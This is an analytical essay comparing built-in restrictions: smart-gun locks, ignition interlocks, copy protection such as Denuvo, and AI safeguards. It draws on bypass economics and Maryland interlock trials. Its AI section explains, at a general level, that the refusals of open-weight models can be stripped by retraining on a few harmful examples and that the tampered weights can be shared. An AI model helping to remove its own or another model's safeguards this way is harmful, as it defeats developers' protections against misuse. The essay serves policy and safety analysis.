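# What smart guns, ignition interlocks and DRM teach about restrictions built into tools

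## How smart guns, ignition interlocks, copy protection and AI safeguards work

A built-in restriction is a feature of a tool that stops it from serving certain users or uses without anyone intervening at that moment. Some handguns fire only for people whose fingerprints are stored in the gun. Some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test, and many computer games run only on the machine of someone who bought a license. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) train their models to refuse certain requests, such as for help making a weapon. These products work very differently but share a practical problem. The tool is often in private hands, and whoever has it can try to defeat the restriction unobserved for as long as their patience and money last.

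A bypass defeats the restriction on the tool itself. Using an unrestricted tool instead, such as a friend's car, is substitution, and no improvement to the device will prevent that. A per-unit bypass takes new work on every copy of the tool, whereas one person can find a shared bypass and pass it to others with almost no effort or expense. A restriction that stops a child or an impatient customer may still fail against a determined owner, meaning someone who holds the tool and will spend money or time, or take legal risks, to remove its restriction.

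### Smart guns

A smart gun, or personalized gun, is a firearm designed to fire only for authorized users. *A Review of Gun Safety Technologies* (Greene, 2013), written for the US National Institute of Justice, describes the two devices inside it. An authentication mechanism establishes who is holding the gun, and a blocking mechanism keeps the gun from firing until authentication succeeds. The whole process should take less time than handling and firing a conventional gun. In Scientific American's *What Makes a "Smart Gun" Smart?*, Donald Sebastian, an engineer of one such system, compares it to a front door, with a key, tumblers that check the key, and a latch.

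Many smart gun designs use a small radio tag as the key, worn in a ring, wristband or badge. A reader in the gun sends out a signal that powers the tag, the tag sends back a code, and the gun unlocks if the code matches. This technology, radio-frequency identification (RFID), is also used in anti-shoplifting labels. The range is deliberately short, about 15 inches for one German pistol, the Armatix iP1. A tag works through gloves, and two police partners can carry tags for each other's guns. But the reader checks only that the tag is near, so anyone who has both the gun and the tag can shoot. This is a weakness at home, because people who keep a gun for emergencies are likely to keep the ring beside it.

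Biometric smart guns recognize the user's body instead of an object the user carries. The most common fingerprint sensor is a grid of tiny plates that detects differences in electrical charge between the skin's ridges and grooves. Software compares the pattern with those of enrolled users and rejects any that differs by more than a set amount. Moisture, dirt and gloves can all spoil the reading. Other designs use a face scan or a PIN. A PIN needs no body sensor but takes a moment to enter. The Maryland Handgun Roster Board's *Status of Personalized Handgun Technology* (2026) lists three personalized handguns on sale. One combines fingerprint and face recognition, another combines fingerprints, a PIN and a Bluetooth link, and the third relies on an RFID ring.

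Combining sensors helps the owner more than it helps security. The fingerprint-and-face gun, from the Colorado company Biofire, unlocks for whichever sensor finds a match first, according to SHOT Business' *Biofire Debuts Smart Gun* (2023). Sebastian calculates that if a fingerprint reader fails to recognize its owner once in 10,000 attempts and a grip sensor once in 1,000, both fail together once in 10 million. That figure assumes the failures are independent, but a wet or injured hand could affect both sensors. (Sebastian has an interest here, because the New Jersey Institute of Technology holds the patents on the grip sensor and Sebastian heads the institute's innovation corporation.) Letting either sensor unlock the gun also gives a stranger two chances. If the sensors wrongly accept strangers with probabilities *a* and *b*, and err independently, the gun accepts a stranger with probability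 *a* + *b* − *ab*, which is higher than the probability for either sensor alone.

After a match, most designs use an electrical circuit to move a physical block out of the way so the gun can fire. The circuit drives a small motor, an electromagnet or a crystal that changes shape under voltage. The block may sit anywhere from the trigger bar to the firing pin, and the rest of the gun is ordinary. In Biofire's pistol, according to Gun Digest's *The Biofire Smart Gun*, the trigger has no mechanical connection to the sear, the part that holds the firing mechanism back until the shot. Pulling the trigger instead sends an electronic signal, and the electronics fire the gun only if it is unlocked. A thief therefore has no separate block to remove, but could attack the electronics. Members of the Maryland board worried about hacking in electronic designs and about removed or modified parts in mechanical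 ones.

Sensors in the grip keep the Biofire gun ready while an authorized user holds it, and it locks when it leaves the user's hand. The gun has no wireless communication, and even the company cannot read the stored biometric data. This protects privacy and prevents remote attacks, but it also means the gun cannot alert anyone elsewhere when someone tries to defeat the lock.

Any such gun can fire for the wrong person or fail to fire for the right one. A looser matching tolerance makes the first error more likely, and a stricter one makes the second more likely. Designers must also decide whether the gun locks or becomes usable by anyone when the battery dies. Police officers fear that the gun will fail to fire when they need it. Greene recounts a 1996 survey by Sandia National Laboratories, with over 300 responses from law enforcement, in which worries about reliability came up almost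 three times as often as any other kind. Kai Kloepfer, Biofire's founder, said in an interview carried by Michigan Public (2023) that the idea is obvious, but nobody had built a gun that always works for its owner.

A smart gun mostly restrains people other than its owner. The National Academy of Engineering's *Technological Options for User-Authorized Handguns* (2005) lists the people it is meant to stop: thieves, who were taking roughly 300,000 guns a year, children who find a gun, relatives who take one to kill themselves, and suspects who seize an officer's weapon. Of the 616 US police officers killed in the line of duty from 1994 to 2003, 50 were killed with their own gun. A smart gun does not stop an enrolled owner who decides to commit murder, and Sebastian says the technology could not have stopped mass shootings with lawfully bought weapons, such as those at Virginia Tech and Aurora.

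### Ignition interlocks

An ignition interlock is a breath-alcohol tester in a car's starting system, and the person it must stop is the one with the keys. Courts and licensing agencies usually order one after a drunk-driving offense. The driver blows into a handset. In most current devices, the breath passes over a fuel cell, where any alcohol reacts and produces a small electric current. The strength of the current indicates the alcohol level. If the level is at or above a set limit, the car will not start, and the driver has to wait before trying again.

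The reference document for ignition interlocks in the United States is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2013). It is voluntary, though many states have built it or a variant into their own rules. It sets the test point at 0.02 grams of alcohol per 210 liters of breath, a quarter of the 0.08 limit long standard in American drunk-driving law. In 20 trials with alcohol-free samples, the device must never block the car. In 20 trials at 0.032, it may let the car start no more than once. With so few trials, a device that wrongly allowed one start in ten would still pass that second test about 39 percent of the time. The agency partly compensates by repeating the trials under heat, cold, vibration and poor power supply.

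Manufacturers widely used semiconductor sensors in early interlocks, before fuel cells became the norm, according to the NHTSA's *Model Specifications for Breath Alcohol Ignition Interlock Devices (BAIIDs)* (2006), a request for comments. State motor vehicle administrators later complained that sensors not specific to alcohol produced false alarms and locked out sober drivers. The 2013 specifications allow any type of sensor but require the device to distinguish alcohol from acetone and cigarette smoke.

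A breath test before starting the car isn't enough, because a sober friend can take it or the driver can drink on the road. The interlock therefore demands further samples at random intervals while the engine runs. In Wisconsin, according to the state transportation department's *Frequently Asked Questions About IIDs* (2025), a driver who fails a retest gets a second one. If the driver fails that too, the device records a violation, switches on the emergency lights and sounds the horn. The driver can then keep going with the horn sounding, or pull over and risk being unable to restart. The interlock physically prevents only the start of a trip, and after that it relies on embarrassment and the recorded violation. One installer in Iowa told NHTSA that the threat of the horn was the greatest single deterrent to having someone else take the test.

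The interlock's data logger records every attempt to start the car, each breath reading and any sign of interference. It was originally meant to detect when someone had started the engine without a breath test. Seals show whether anyone has disconnected the interlock. The driver must also bring the car in at regular intervals so that a technician can download the log, check the sensor's accuracy and look for signs of bypass. If the driver skips a visit, the driver first gets warnings, and then the car will not start. The sensor must stay accurate for at least 37 days, which covers a 30-day period plus a week's grace.

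All four technologies accomplish little without supervision, meaning people or institutions that read the tool's records and act on signs of bypass. For interlocks, the supervisor is typically a court, a probation office or a motor vehicle agency. Voas and Marques (1992), in *Alcohol Ignition Interlock Service Support*, drew this lesson from an early California program, where the authorities often did little even after learning of a bypass. Take-up, the share of intended users who actually have the restricted tool, was also a problem there. In one county, about a third of the drivers whom courts had sentenced to an interlock had no record of getting one.

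This need for protection against the user helps explain why ignition interlocks, an idea from the 1960s, came into widespread use only in the 1990s. Some researchers tried to measure impairment directly with a skill test that the driver had to pass, but people's performance varied too much from one occasion to the next. Breath testing looked better, and engineers showed a car with a breath interlock to the Department of Transportation in 1970, according to Voas (2014), in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*. (A guide for motor vehicle administrators that Nannini (2024) submitted to Rhode Island's legislature dates the first successful demonstration to 1972.) Voas contrasts the interlock with the pocket breath testers of the same era, which police officers carried and maintained themselves. An interlock is left with a driver who may want it to fail, and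 it took years to develop ways to prevent drivers from defeating it, or at least to reveal when they had.

The administrators' guide credits public anger over drunk driving for the interest in interlocks in the 1980s, and the first American program opened in Colorado in 1985, before the national standard of 1992. Engineering was therefore probably not the only cause. Since 1992, manufacturers have added cameras that show who is blowing, satellite positioning, and daily or immediate reports in place of monthly downloads. The simplest way around all of these measures is still to drive another car that has no interlock.

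### Copy protection

Digital rights management, or DRM, covers technical limits on copying or using software, music, films or books. Its basic method is encryption. The seller scrambles a film, for example, so that it plays only with the right key. Encryption ordinarily lets two people who trust each other keep a message from an eavesdropper, but in DRM the recipient is also the suspected eavesdropper. The customer's player, phone or computer must contain the key and use it to unscramble the film. The manufacturer can hide the key in a chip or in tangled code, but the device can't play the film without it. Anyone who captures the unscrambled film has a file with no technical restrictions.

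Online license checks keep part of the secret on the seller's server, out of the customer's reach. The program contacts the server, which confirms that this customer may run it on this machine, so a plain copy is useless on a second computer. But the code that sends the request and acts on the answer still runs on the customer's hardware, so the seller also has to stop people from altering that code.

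Denuvo, a protection system for PC games that appeared around 2014, shields a game's licensing system from alteration. According to its owner, Irdeto (2020), it binds the license to the player's hardware at the first launch, which needs an internet connection, and asks for another connection only after the player installs a patch or changes the hardware significantly. Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, however, describes a limited number of activations, periodic contact with Denuvo's servers, and games that will stop working if those servers ever disappear. The independent account deserves more weight on the burden for paying customers, because Irdeto's comes from a marketing leaflet. Denuvo also rewrites parts of the game to run inside a virtual machine, in effect a made-up processor, which makes it very laborious to work out what the code does.

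Irdeto's Denuvo copy protection is meant to delay piracy. Irdeto advertises protection for the "initial sales window", up to 180 days, because heavily marketed games earn most of their money around release. Delay is a realistic goal because removing Denuvo from a game takes rare skill. Tom's Hardware counts apparently only two people actively doing it between 2020 and 2025. But when one of them succeeds, everyone else can download the result, which makes this the clearest case of a shared bypass.

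### AI safeguards and downloadable models

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developer sets by training it on enormous amounts of writing. Safeguards are meant to keep such a model from helping with harmful requests, and they are built in at different places.

Refusal training changes the model's weights. After general training, the developer trains the model further on dangerous requests paired with refusals, until it tends to decline such requests. Most of what the model has learned stays in place, so a model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still contain the relevant chemistry.

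A filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads the user's request, the draft answer or both, and blocks what looks dangerous. The developer can tighten the filter without changing the main model.

The earliest AI safeguard is removing hazardous material from the training data. If the model never reads detailed texts on, say, cultivating dangerous viruses, there is less for anyone to unlock later. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), whose *TAMPERBENCH* toolkit tests how well safeguards survive alteration, call this family of methods "ignorance-based". Legitimate users lose the same knowledge, and a capable adversary who has the missing material may be able to supply it to the model.

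How well these measures work depends heavily on who has the model's weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and customers exchange text with it over a network without ever holding the model itself. The provider can keep filters in place, log suspicious use, close accounts and fix a weakness for all customers at once. Wording that gets past the safeguards can spread quickly among users, but it stops working when the provider blocks it. Some providers let customers retrain a hosted model, which creates another way to bypass the safeguards, but this happens on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect the data and the result.

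An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Downloading removes several protections. The filters are separate programs that the new holder need not run, nobody else sees the requests, and the provider cannot recall the file or force a fix onto it. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer put into the weights before release, namely refusals and gaps in knowledge, and the holder can change the weights too. Hossain and colleagues define tampering as changing the parameters, or the model's internal states as it runs, in a way that stops the safeguards from working. They count tampering as successful only if the model's general abilities largely survive, because a broken model is of little use even if it agrees to every request.

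Earlier work found that retraining a model on a few harmful examples can be enough to suppress its refusals, and that retraining for innocent purposes can weaken them by accident. Besides building in protections before release, developers can defend a model during retraining or try to repair it afterwards, but only if they control the retraining. When someone else downloads the weights and retrains the model, only the earlier protections remain. The altered model is a file, so whoever made it can post it for others to use, as with a cracked game.

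### The four compared

People who buy smart guns generally want the restriction to work, because it protects them and their families from other people. Interlocks and DRM restrict the holder, who gains from defeating them. The safeguards of an open-weight model do the same whenever the holder wants what they block. Interlocks offset the incentive to defeat them with supervision, but DRM has only a limited form of supervision, the license server.

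People can share instructions for defeating a gun lock or an interlock, but each owner must still carry them out on a physical object, and the interlock may record the attempt. A flaw common to every electronic gun of one model would be easier to exploit, so the "per-unit" entries for hardware become less accurate as more of the mechanism becomes software.

The stakes also differ greatly. More than 10,000 people a year die in alcohol-related crashes in the United States, according to *Ignition Interlock Program Best Practices*, from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA). Tom's Hardware reports a University of North Carolina estimate that a cracked game loses about 20 percent of its revenue over the first 12 weeks. The harm from a failed AI safeguard is the hardest to state, because it depends on what the model can do and what the user could have found elsewhere.

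| | Smart gun | Ignition interlock | DRM, such as Denuvo | AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wants the restriction | The buyer, some police forces and legislators | Courts and licensing agencies | The publisher | The developer, and governments worried about misuse |
| Whom it restrains | Thieves, children, anyone who grabs the gun | The driver under the order | The customer, and people who would copy from the customer | Hosted: customers. Open-weight: whoever downloads the model |
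| Who holds the tool | The owner, until someone takes it | The driver | The customer | Hosted: the provider. Open-weight: the user |
| Whether a bypass spreads | Mostly per-unit | Mostly per-unit, with a risk of detection each time | Shared: one cracked copy serves everyone | Hosted: shared until the provider blocks it. Open-weight: shared, with no recall |
| Who supervises | Usually nobody | A court, probation office or motor vehicle agency, using the log | A license server, at certain moments | Hosted: the provider. Open-weight: nobody |
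| What a failure costs | A child or thief fires the gun, or the owner cannot fire in an emergency | A drunk driver on the road, or a sober one stranded | Lost early sales, or a paying customer locked out | Anything from a rude answer to help with a weapon, or a refusal of legitimate work |

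## Why a built-in restriction should hold or fail: arguments from economics and security

Even if two restrictions are equally hard to defeat, one may fare much worse because a person who defeats it can pass the result to everybody else. *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (Biddle, England and colleagues, 2002) is the best-known statement of this idea, applied to music and films. It uses "darknet" to mean all the channels through which people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed around a dormitory. (The word now usually means hidden parts of the internet.) All four authors worked for Microsoft, which wanted copy protection to work, so their pessimism about it carries some weight.

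### One leaked copy

Their argument assumes that some recipients of any mass-market work will have it in a form they can copy, that people will copy a work if they can and it interests them, and that fast connections link those people to one another.

Copy protection can only affect the initial leak. Some of a publisher's millions of anonymous customers are experts, and sooner or later one of them breaks the protection, or somebody leaks the work before the publisher has applied any. The leaked copy is unprotected, so even an unskilled customer can get the same file as the expert and pass it on. Stronger protection may delay the leak, but it doesn't slow the copying afterwards.

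Schneier (2001), a security specialist, had made a similar point by comparing copy protection with a safe. A safe that keeps out 99.9 percent of burglars is a good safe, because a burglar skilled enough to open it will rarely try. Copy protection that stops the same share of attackers fails, because the one in a thousand who succeeds can write a program that lets everyone else break it. If *n* people try independently, each with probability *p* of success, the protection survives with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 100,000 people trying and a success rate of one in 100,000, that is about 37 percent. At Schneier's one in a thousand, it is effectively zero. Real attempts aren't independent. Attackers teach one another, which raises the risk, but an obstacle that stops one expert may also stop the rest.

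The damage also depends on how easily copies spread. Biddle and colleagues argue that even sophisticated protection would be useless if copies reached everyone interested at once, while even weak protection would be highly effective if people lived in small groups that never exchanged anything with each other. Real networks lie somewhere between, and the engineers had no measurements of how fast copies spread through them. The law can slow the spread, as when legal action effectively closed Napster, which started the file-sharing boom in 1999, by targeting its central index. Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, so lawyers had few people to target. The engineers still expected friends to go on swapping files, and popular titles to spread from one group of friends to the next.

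People can share a method for breaking a restriction as well as the film it protects. Biddle and colleagues call a system weak against "break-once, break everywhere" attacks if a method that works on one player works on all the others, as it did with the scrambling system on DVDs. A strong system gives each device its own secret, so that breaking one reveals nothing useful about the next. Biddle also defended Palladium, a hardware security scheme that Microsoft was planning, on these grounds. Wagner (2002) objected in *Re: Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM* that whether separate secrets limit the damage depends on the application. Breaking one machine exposes only one person if each machine holds just its owner's medical records, but it is enough to release a film that every machine can play.

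The darknet argument applies fully to games and downloadable AI models, but much less to guns and cars, which nobody can copy like a file.

### Secrets in the owner's hands

Copy protection leaves the key inside the customer's own player. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that campaigns against DRM, says it is impossible to hide something well in equipment that an adversary can take home. In *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software*, Schneier argues that almost any measure works against an average user but none works against a skilled attacker, because the attacker controls the computer and can take the program apart. On this view, secure hardware delays attackers by a few years at most.

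In theory, a software restriction can hold even on a machine the attacker controls. Basile, De Sutter and colleagues (2023), in *Design, Implementation, and Automation of a Risk Management Approach*, note that newer cryptographic techniques offer strong guarantees in this setting, but slow programs down so much that they are rarely practical. Anderson (2020), in *Copyright and DRM*, gives a more useful option, which is to keep a critical part of the program where the customer cannot copy it, such as in a plug-in device or on a remote server. Otherwise, in Anderson's experience, hobbyists always break the scheme eventually. Much of the software industry has since moved its programs online and sells subscriptions, which largely removes the problem.

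Defenders of built-in restrictions reply that a restriction can succeed without lasting forever, if defeating it takes more money or effort than the result is worth, or if it holds until defeat no longer matters. Basile and colleagues describe practical software protection as an effort to delay attackers and reduce their return. Sometimes even a weak restriction is enough. In 1981 Anderson worked for a company whose stock-control program periodically stopped and displayed a message telling the user to phone for a code. A customer who understood the mechanism could easily have defeated it, but the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk, who simply phoned for the code.

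Microsoft applied the same idea to its Xbox One console and put a dollar figure on it. Console makers sell the machine below cost and earn their money on games, so piracy threatens the whole business. According to 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an account of a Microsoft engineer's talk, the designers treated the owner as the attacker and wanted a hack to cost more than ten games, about $600. They accepted that someone with a chip laboratory might get in. The deepest layer of the protection lasted about 12 years, until the researcher Markus Gaasedelen compromised an early version of the console in 2026. By then Microsoft had been selling its next console for more than five years. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The "Unhackable" Xbox One* describes his method as far beyond most development teams, so repeating it on another console is expensive. But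 the break also lets attackers decrypt games, as Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) notes, and anyone can copy a decrypted game.

Another version of the reply is that a system can survive being broken if its makers can repair it. In *Self-Protecting Digital Content*, Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2003) point to credit cards, whose magnetic stripe is fundamentally insecure but whose networks have kept fraud below 0.1 percent. DVD protection failed so badly partly because nobody could fix it without making existing players obsolete. They proposed putting security code on each disc, so that new releases could correct flaws found in old ones. Even fairly weak protection could then discourage casual copying and leave the police to pursue a smaller number of professional pirates. They worked for a company that held patents on such technology. The card comparison overstates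 what DRM can achieve, because a bank sees each transaction and can refuse the next, whereas a publisher seldom sees a copied film change hands. Kocher and colleagues concede that no player technology can eliminate piracy over file-sharing networks.

A restriction's designer also has trouble knowing how hard it will be to bypass. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Schrittwieser, 2023) reviewed 571 papers on obfuscation, which means deliberately making code hard to understand. The field has no accepted way to measure how strong such protection is, because attackers can reach their goals by many routes. The difficulty of a bypass depends on the easiest route, and the designer may not have thought of it.

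### A worked example

Suppose a million people own a restricted tool and 100,000 of them would like to be rid of the restriction. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) What removal is worth to those 100,000 is spread evenly from nothing to $1,000. An owner goes ahead if that value, *v*, exceeds the full cost of the bypass:

*v* > *c* + *qF*

Here *c* is what the owner pays for the bypass, *q* is the chance of getting caught and *F* is the penalty.

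If a bypass costs $500 per unit and there is no penalty for using it, the 50,000 owners who value removal at more than $500 will buy it, spending $25 million in total. The rest will put up with the restriction.

A shared bypass costs $50,000 once and nothing afterwards. No owner would pay that alone, because removing the restriction is worth at most $1,000 to any of them. But a hundred owners could contribute $500 each, or a hobbyist could do the work for fun. Once the bypass exists, all 100,000 owners use it, at an average cost of 50 cents each.

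| Illustrative case | Owners who use a per-unit bypass | Owners who use a shared bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case: $500 each, or $50,000 once | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Bypass costs ten times as much | 0 | 100,000, if someone still produces it |
| Bypass costs a fifth as much | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Starting case, with an expected penalty of $200 per owner | 30,000 | 80,000 |
| Starting case, but no bypass exists for the first two of five years | About 16,700 | 100,000, after two years |

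A tenfold increase in price ends the trade in per-unit bypasses, but a shared bypass still averages only $5 per owner. Its cost affects only whether and when someone produces it. The advantage of requiring a separate bypass for each unit can also disappear. If competition lowers the price to $100, nearly as many owners escape the restriction as with a shared bypass.

Penalties reduce both kinds of bypass because they fall on each user. A 10 percent chance of a $2,000 fine is an expected penalty of $200, which deters 20,000 owners in either case. Penalties only work, though, if someone can catch the users who bypass the restriction. The interlock's log makes that possible, but nobody monitors an AI model that runs on its user's own computer.

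The delay row is based on the assumption that the restriction is equally annoying throughout the tool's five-year life. After two years, removal is worth only 60 percent of *v*, so a $500 bypass attracts only owners whose *v* is above $833. A free bypass still attracts everyone, but by then the restriction has held for two of the five years. If the seller makes most of its money early, that may be long enough.

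The availability of unrestricted tools limits what hardening can achieve. If one costs $300, the 70,000 owners who would pay more than that to remove the restriction will buy it instead of the $500 bypass, so raising the price of the bypass to $5,000 would stop none of them.

Counting owners can also make a restriction look better than it is. Even after all 100,000 owners who mind the restriction have defeated it, it still works on the 90 percent of tools whose owners never minded it. With the $500 per-unit bypass, half of the 100,000 stay restricted, but if the harm each owner would do is proportional to *v*, the restriction prevents only a quarter of the harm, because the owners who buy the bypass are the ones who would do more harm.

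A seller can also influence how many customers want to bypass a restriction. A protected song is less useful than an unprotected copy, so Biddle and colleagues expected that many vendors would earn more by dropping protection and competing with pirates on convenience and price. A seller who charges much more than a bypass costs gives customers a reason to find one. In Park and Scotchmer's economic model of DRM, technical protection generally leads to lower prices than perfect legal enforcement would.

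### From one device to a whole population

A restriction can work on every tool that has it and still do little good, because few of the intended users have it or because they turn to something else. A simple formula puts these together:

population benefit = (take-up × effect on those covered) − substitution

Suppose the drivers a court program is meant to cover would cause 1,000 crashes a year without ignition interlocks. If 30 percent of them have the device, and they are as dangerous as the others, they would cause 300 of those crashes. A device that prevents 60 percent of crashes in the restricted car prevents 180. If these drivers then cause 60 crashes in other cars that they would otherwise have caused in their own, the program prevents a net 120 crashes, or 12 percent of the original 1,000.

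In this example, raising the effect from 60 to 90 percent would add 9 percentage points before substitution, and doubling take-up would add 18. But take-up is rarely random. If the most dangerous drivers avoid the device, and the 30 percent of drivers who have it would otherwise cause only 15 percent of the crashes, the benefit halves. Researchers also have to avoid subtracting substitution twice, because a study that counts all crashes by the covered drivers, in any car, already includes it.

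### Risk compensation

A restriction may also have less effect on the people it covers because they change their behavior, which economists call risk compensation or offsetting behavior. The economist Sam Peltzman made the classic case for it in 1975, after the US government had required seat belts and other safety features in cars. He argued that drivers weigh the benefit of speed against the harm they would suffer in a crash. A seat belt reduces that harm, so they drive faster, which puts pedestrians in more danger because the belt doesn't protect them.

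Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found evidence of some increase in risk-taking after the rules came in. He also found that total deaths had not fallen, as Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* recounts. But driving would have to become much riskier to cancel the rules' whole benefit. Suppose crashes kill 80 people in cars and 20 people outside them. If belts cut an occupant's risk of death in a given crash by 40 percent, the 80 deaths become 48 and the total falls to 68. Crashes would have to increase by 47 percent to bring the total back to 100.

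Later studies mostly found a smaller offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the direct benefit of the safety features appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or none. But Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, estimated a sizeable offset, though imprecisely, and expected only a modest net reduction in deaths from the policies of the time.

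Deaths among people outside the car are a cleaner test. If belts make drivers careless, those deaths should rise as belt use rises. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used belt-use records from every US state and found no significant sign of such a rise. Belt use did reduce total deaths, although by much less than the government had estimated. In a 2023 reassessment that FORRT lists as a successful replication, Anderson and colleagues found that the stricter type of belt law was associated with 5 to 9 percent fewer deaths among people in cars.

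Together these results make a full offset unlikely for ordinary drivers, but a partial one is still possible. The offset may be larger for people who gain a lot from taking risks. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One racing from 1963 to 1973, estimates that safety changes left the number of driver casualties unchanged.

Safety devices can also make people less careful at home. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) cite research in which people took fewer precautions to keep children away from cigarette lighters that had a safety device. The owner of a smart gun might likewise leave it loaded on a nightstand. If the lock prevented 90 percent of shootings by children who found the gun, but children found it five times as often, these shootings would fall by 50 percent instead of 90.

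### Predictions

These arguments lead to eight predictions that evidence could contradict:

1. Once a shared bypass is out, a restriction should stop working for nearly everyone who wants it gone, and most of its benefit should come before that date.
2. Per-unit restrictions should stop many casual users, but the people who still defeat them should be disproportionately those with the strongest motives.
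3. Bypass should become rarer when someone reads the tool's records and punishes tampering, even if the device itself stays the same.
4. If a restriction works only by raising the cost of misuse, its effect should fade after its removal.
5. Where unrestricted tools are cheap and easy to get, hardening the restricted ones should mostly increase substitution.
6. Low take-up should keep the population benefit small even for a device that works very well on those who have it.
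7. Restrictions that inconvenience paying customers should cost the seller some sales, and in some markets dropping them should increase revenue.
8. Risk compensation should reduce the benefit of a safety device without cancelling it, and should show up as more harm to people the device does not protect, or as careless storage.

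## Trials and follow-up studies of ignition interlocks

Of the three older technologies, only ignition interlocks have been tested in trials that randomly assigned the restriction. A licensing agency can run such a trial because it already decides which convicted drivers need an interlock, whereas people choose their own guns and games. Random assignment matters because drivers who accept an interlock may already be more careful than those who refuse. If the randomly assigned groups are large enough, they should be about equally careful, so a later difference between them probably comes from the program. Two such trials took place, both in Maryland. A third trial there randomized how closely officials or researchers supervised drivers who were all in the interlock program.

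### Violations during the program

*Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses* (Beck, Rauch and colleagues, 1999) reports a trial of 1,387 drivers who had committed at least two alcohol violations in five years or three in ten. All of them had lost their licenses and applied to drive again, and a board of physicians had found them recovered enough to do so. The trial therefore did not include offenders who never applied. The researchers randomly assigned 698 drivers to the interlock program and 689 to a comparison group. For one year, the interlock drivers could legally drive only cars with the device. Most of the comparison drivers had to report regularly to a probation monitor, who checked whether they were attending treatment and whether they were still drinking. Because most of the comparison group was also supervised, a benefit from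 interlocks was harder to show than it would have been against a group with no supervision.

In that year, 17 interlock drivers (2.4 percent) and 46 comparison drivers (6.7 percent) had an alcohol violation. This is a 64 percent reduction, though with so few violations the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37 to 79 percent. Police also miss most drunk driving, and Beck and colleagues cite estimates of at least 200 drunk trips per arrest. These missed trips would bias the comparison only if police catch one group more readily than the other.

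Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions*, repeated the experiment with 1,927 drivers who enrolled in 2000 and 2001 and had an average of 3.3 earlier violations. This time the program lasted two years, and the researchers followed the drivers for two more years. During the program, the interlock group had 66 violations and the slightly larger comparison group had 99. After the researchers adjusted for age, driving record and other differences, the interlock group's risk was 36 percent lower.

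| | Beck and colleagues | Rauch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers in the interlock and comparison groups | 698 and 689 | 944 and 983 |
| Length of the interlock program | 1 year | 2 years |
| Interlock group: had a device and no waiver | 57% | 56% |
| Interlock group: had a waiver for some or all of the time | 29% | 22% |
| Interlock group: never complied | 14% | 22% |
| Risk of a violation during the program | 64% lower | 36% lower |
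| Risk in the same length of time afterwards | 33% higher, not statistically significant | 26% lower |
| Risk over the whole study | 36% lower | 32% lower |

### Drivers who never got the device

Only 56 percent of the interlock group in the second trial had the device for the full two years. Another 22 percent never met the program's conditions, so their licenses stayed suspended. For some or all of the two years, the remaining drivers had a waiver that the state offered to people without a car.

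Both trials nevertheless used an intent-to-treat analysis, which counts every driver in the group to which they were randomly assigned. A driver who ignored the order to get an interlock and was then caught driving drunk counts as a failure of the interlock program. Leaving such drivers out would undo the randomization. In the second trial, drivers who installed an interlock had a 51 percent lower risk of a violation than the comparison group, while those who never complied had 1.31 times the comparison group's risk. The interlock may not have caused all of that reduction, because people who keep appointments and follow official instructions may well drink and drive less anyway. The comparison group contains just as many uncooperative people, and researchers can't identify and remove them.

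The 36 percent reduction is therefore the effect of putting someone in the program, which is what a legislature needs to know. The effect is probably larger for drivers who have the device. At the comparison group's rate, the interlock group would have had about 95 violations instead of 66. If all 29 avoided violations would have been committed by the 640 drivers who had an interlock at some point, and those drivers were otherwise of average risk, then the device cut their violations by about 45 percent.

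That estimate assumes the program had no effect on drivers without a device, which Rauch and colleagues doubt. Drivers with waivers still had the interlock restriction in bold red letters on their licenses, which may have discouraged some of them from taking somebody else's car. In the first trial, 158 drivers signed a waiver for the whole year, and only 2 of the group's 17 offenders had waivers. But people without a car drive less, so they would probably have had few violations anyway.

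### The device or the supervision

The first program reduced violations by almost twice as much as the second, although the device and the rules were much the same. Rauch and colleagues think supervision was the main reason. During the first trial, staff at Maryland's Motor Vehicle Administration watched the interlock drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules or sent them back to the medical board. By the second trial, all of those staff had moved on and almost nobody enforced the rules. Drivers could disconnect the interlock, refuse retests or repeatedly fail breath tests without penalty, and at the end of the two years the agency sent them a letter congratulating them on completing the program.

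Rauch and colleagues also considered other explanations for the weaker effect. The longer program can't account for it, because the gap between the two groups widened over the two years. More drivers refused to comply in the second trial, but those who installed the device also had a smaller advantage over the comparison group than installers in the first trial. The researchers couldn't rule out a change in policing. Maryland lowered its legal alcohol limit from 0.10 to 0.08 in October 2001, during the second trial. Chance may also have contributed, since the second trial's result is compatible with any reduction from 13 to 53 percent, a range that overlaps the first trial's.

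Maryland's lax supervision continued for years after the second trial's drivers enrolled. *Parole and Probation Division doesn't keep track of DUI interlock program* (Poinski, 2010) reports that state auditors criticized the Division of Parole and Probation in 2007 and again in 2010 for poor monitoring of the interlock program. Judges often did not learn that a driver had failed the tests. One driver with three earlier convictions violated probation 14 times in six months, according to the Washington Examiner's *Md. parole officers fail to report drunken drivers' violations*. The interlock blocked this driver's repeated attempts to drive after drinking without anyone having to read its log. But the authorities did nothing with the log's repeated warnings about this driver, who could have borrowed another car at any time.

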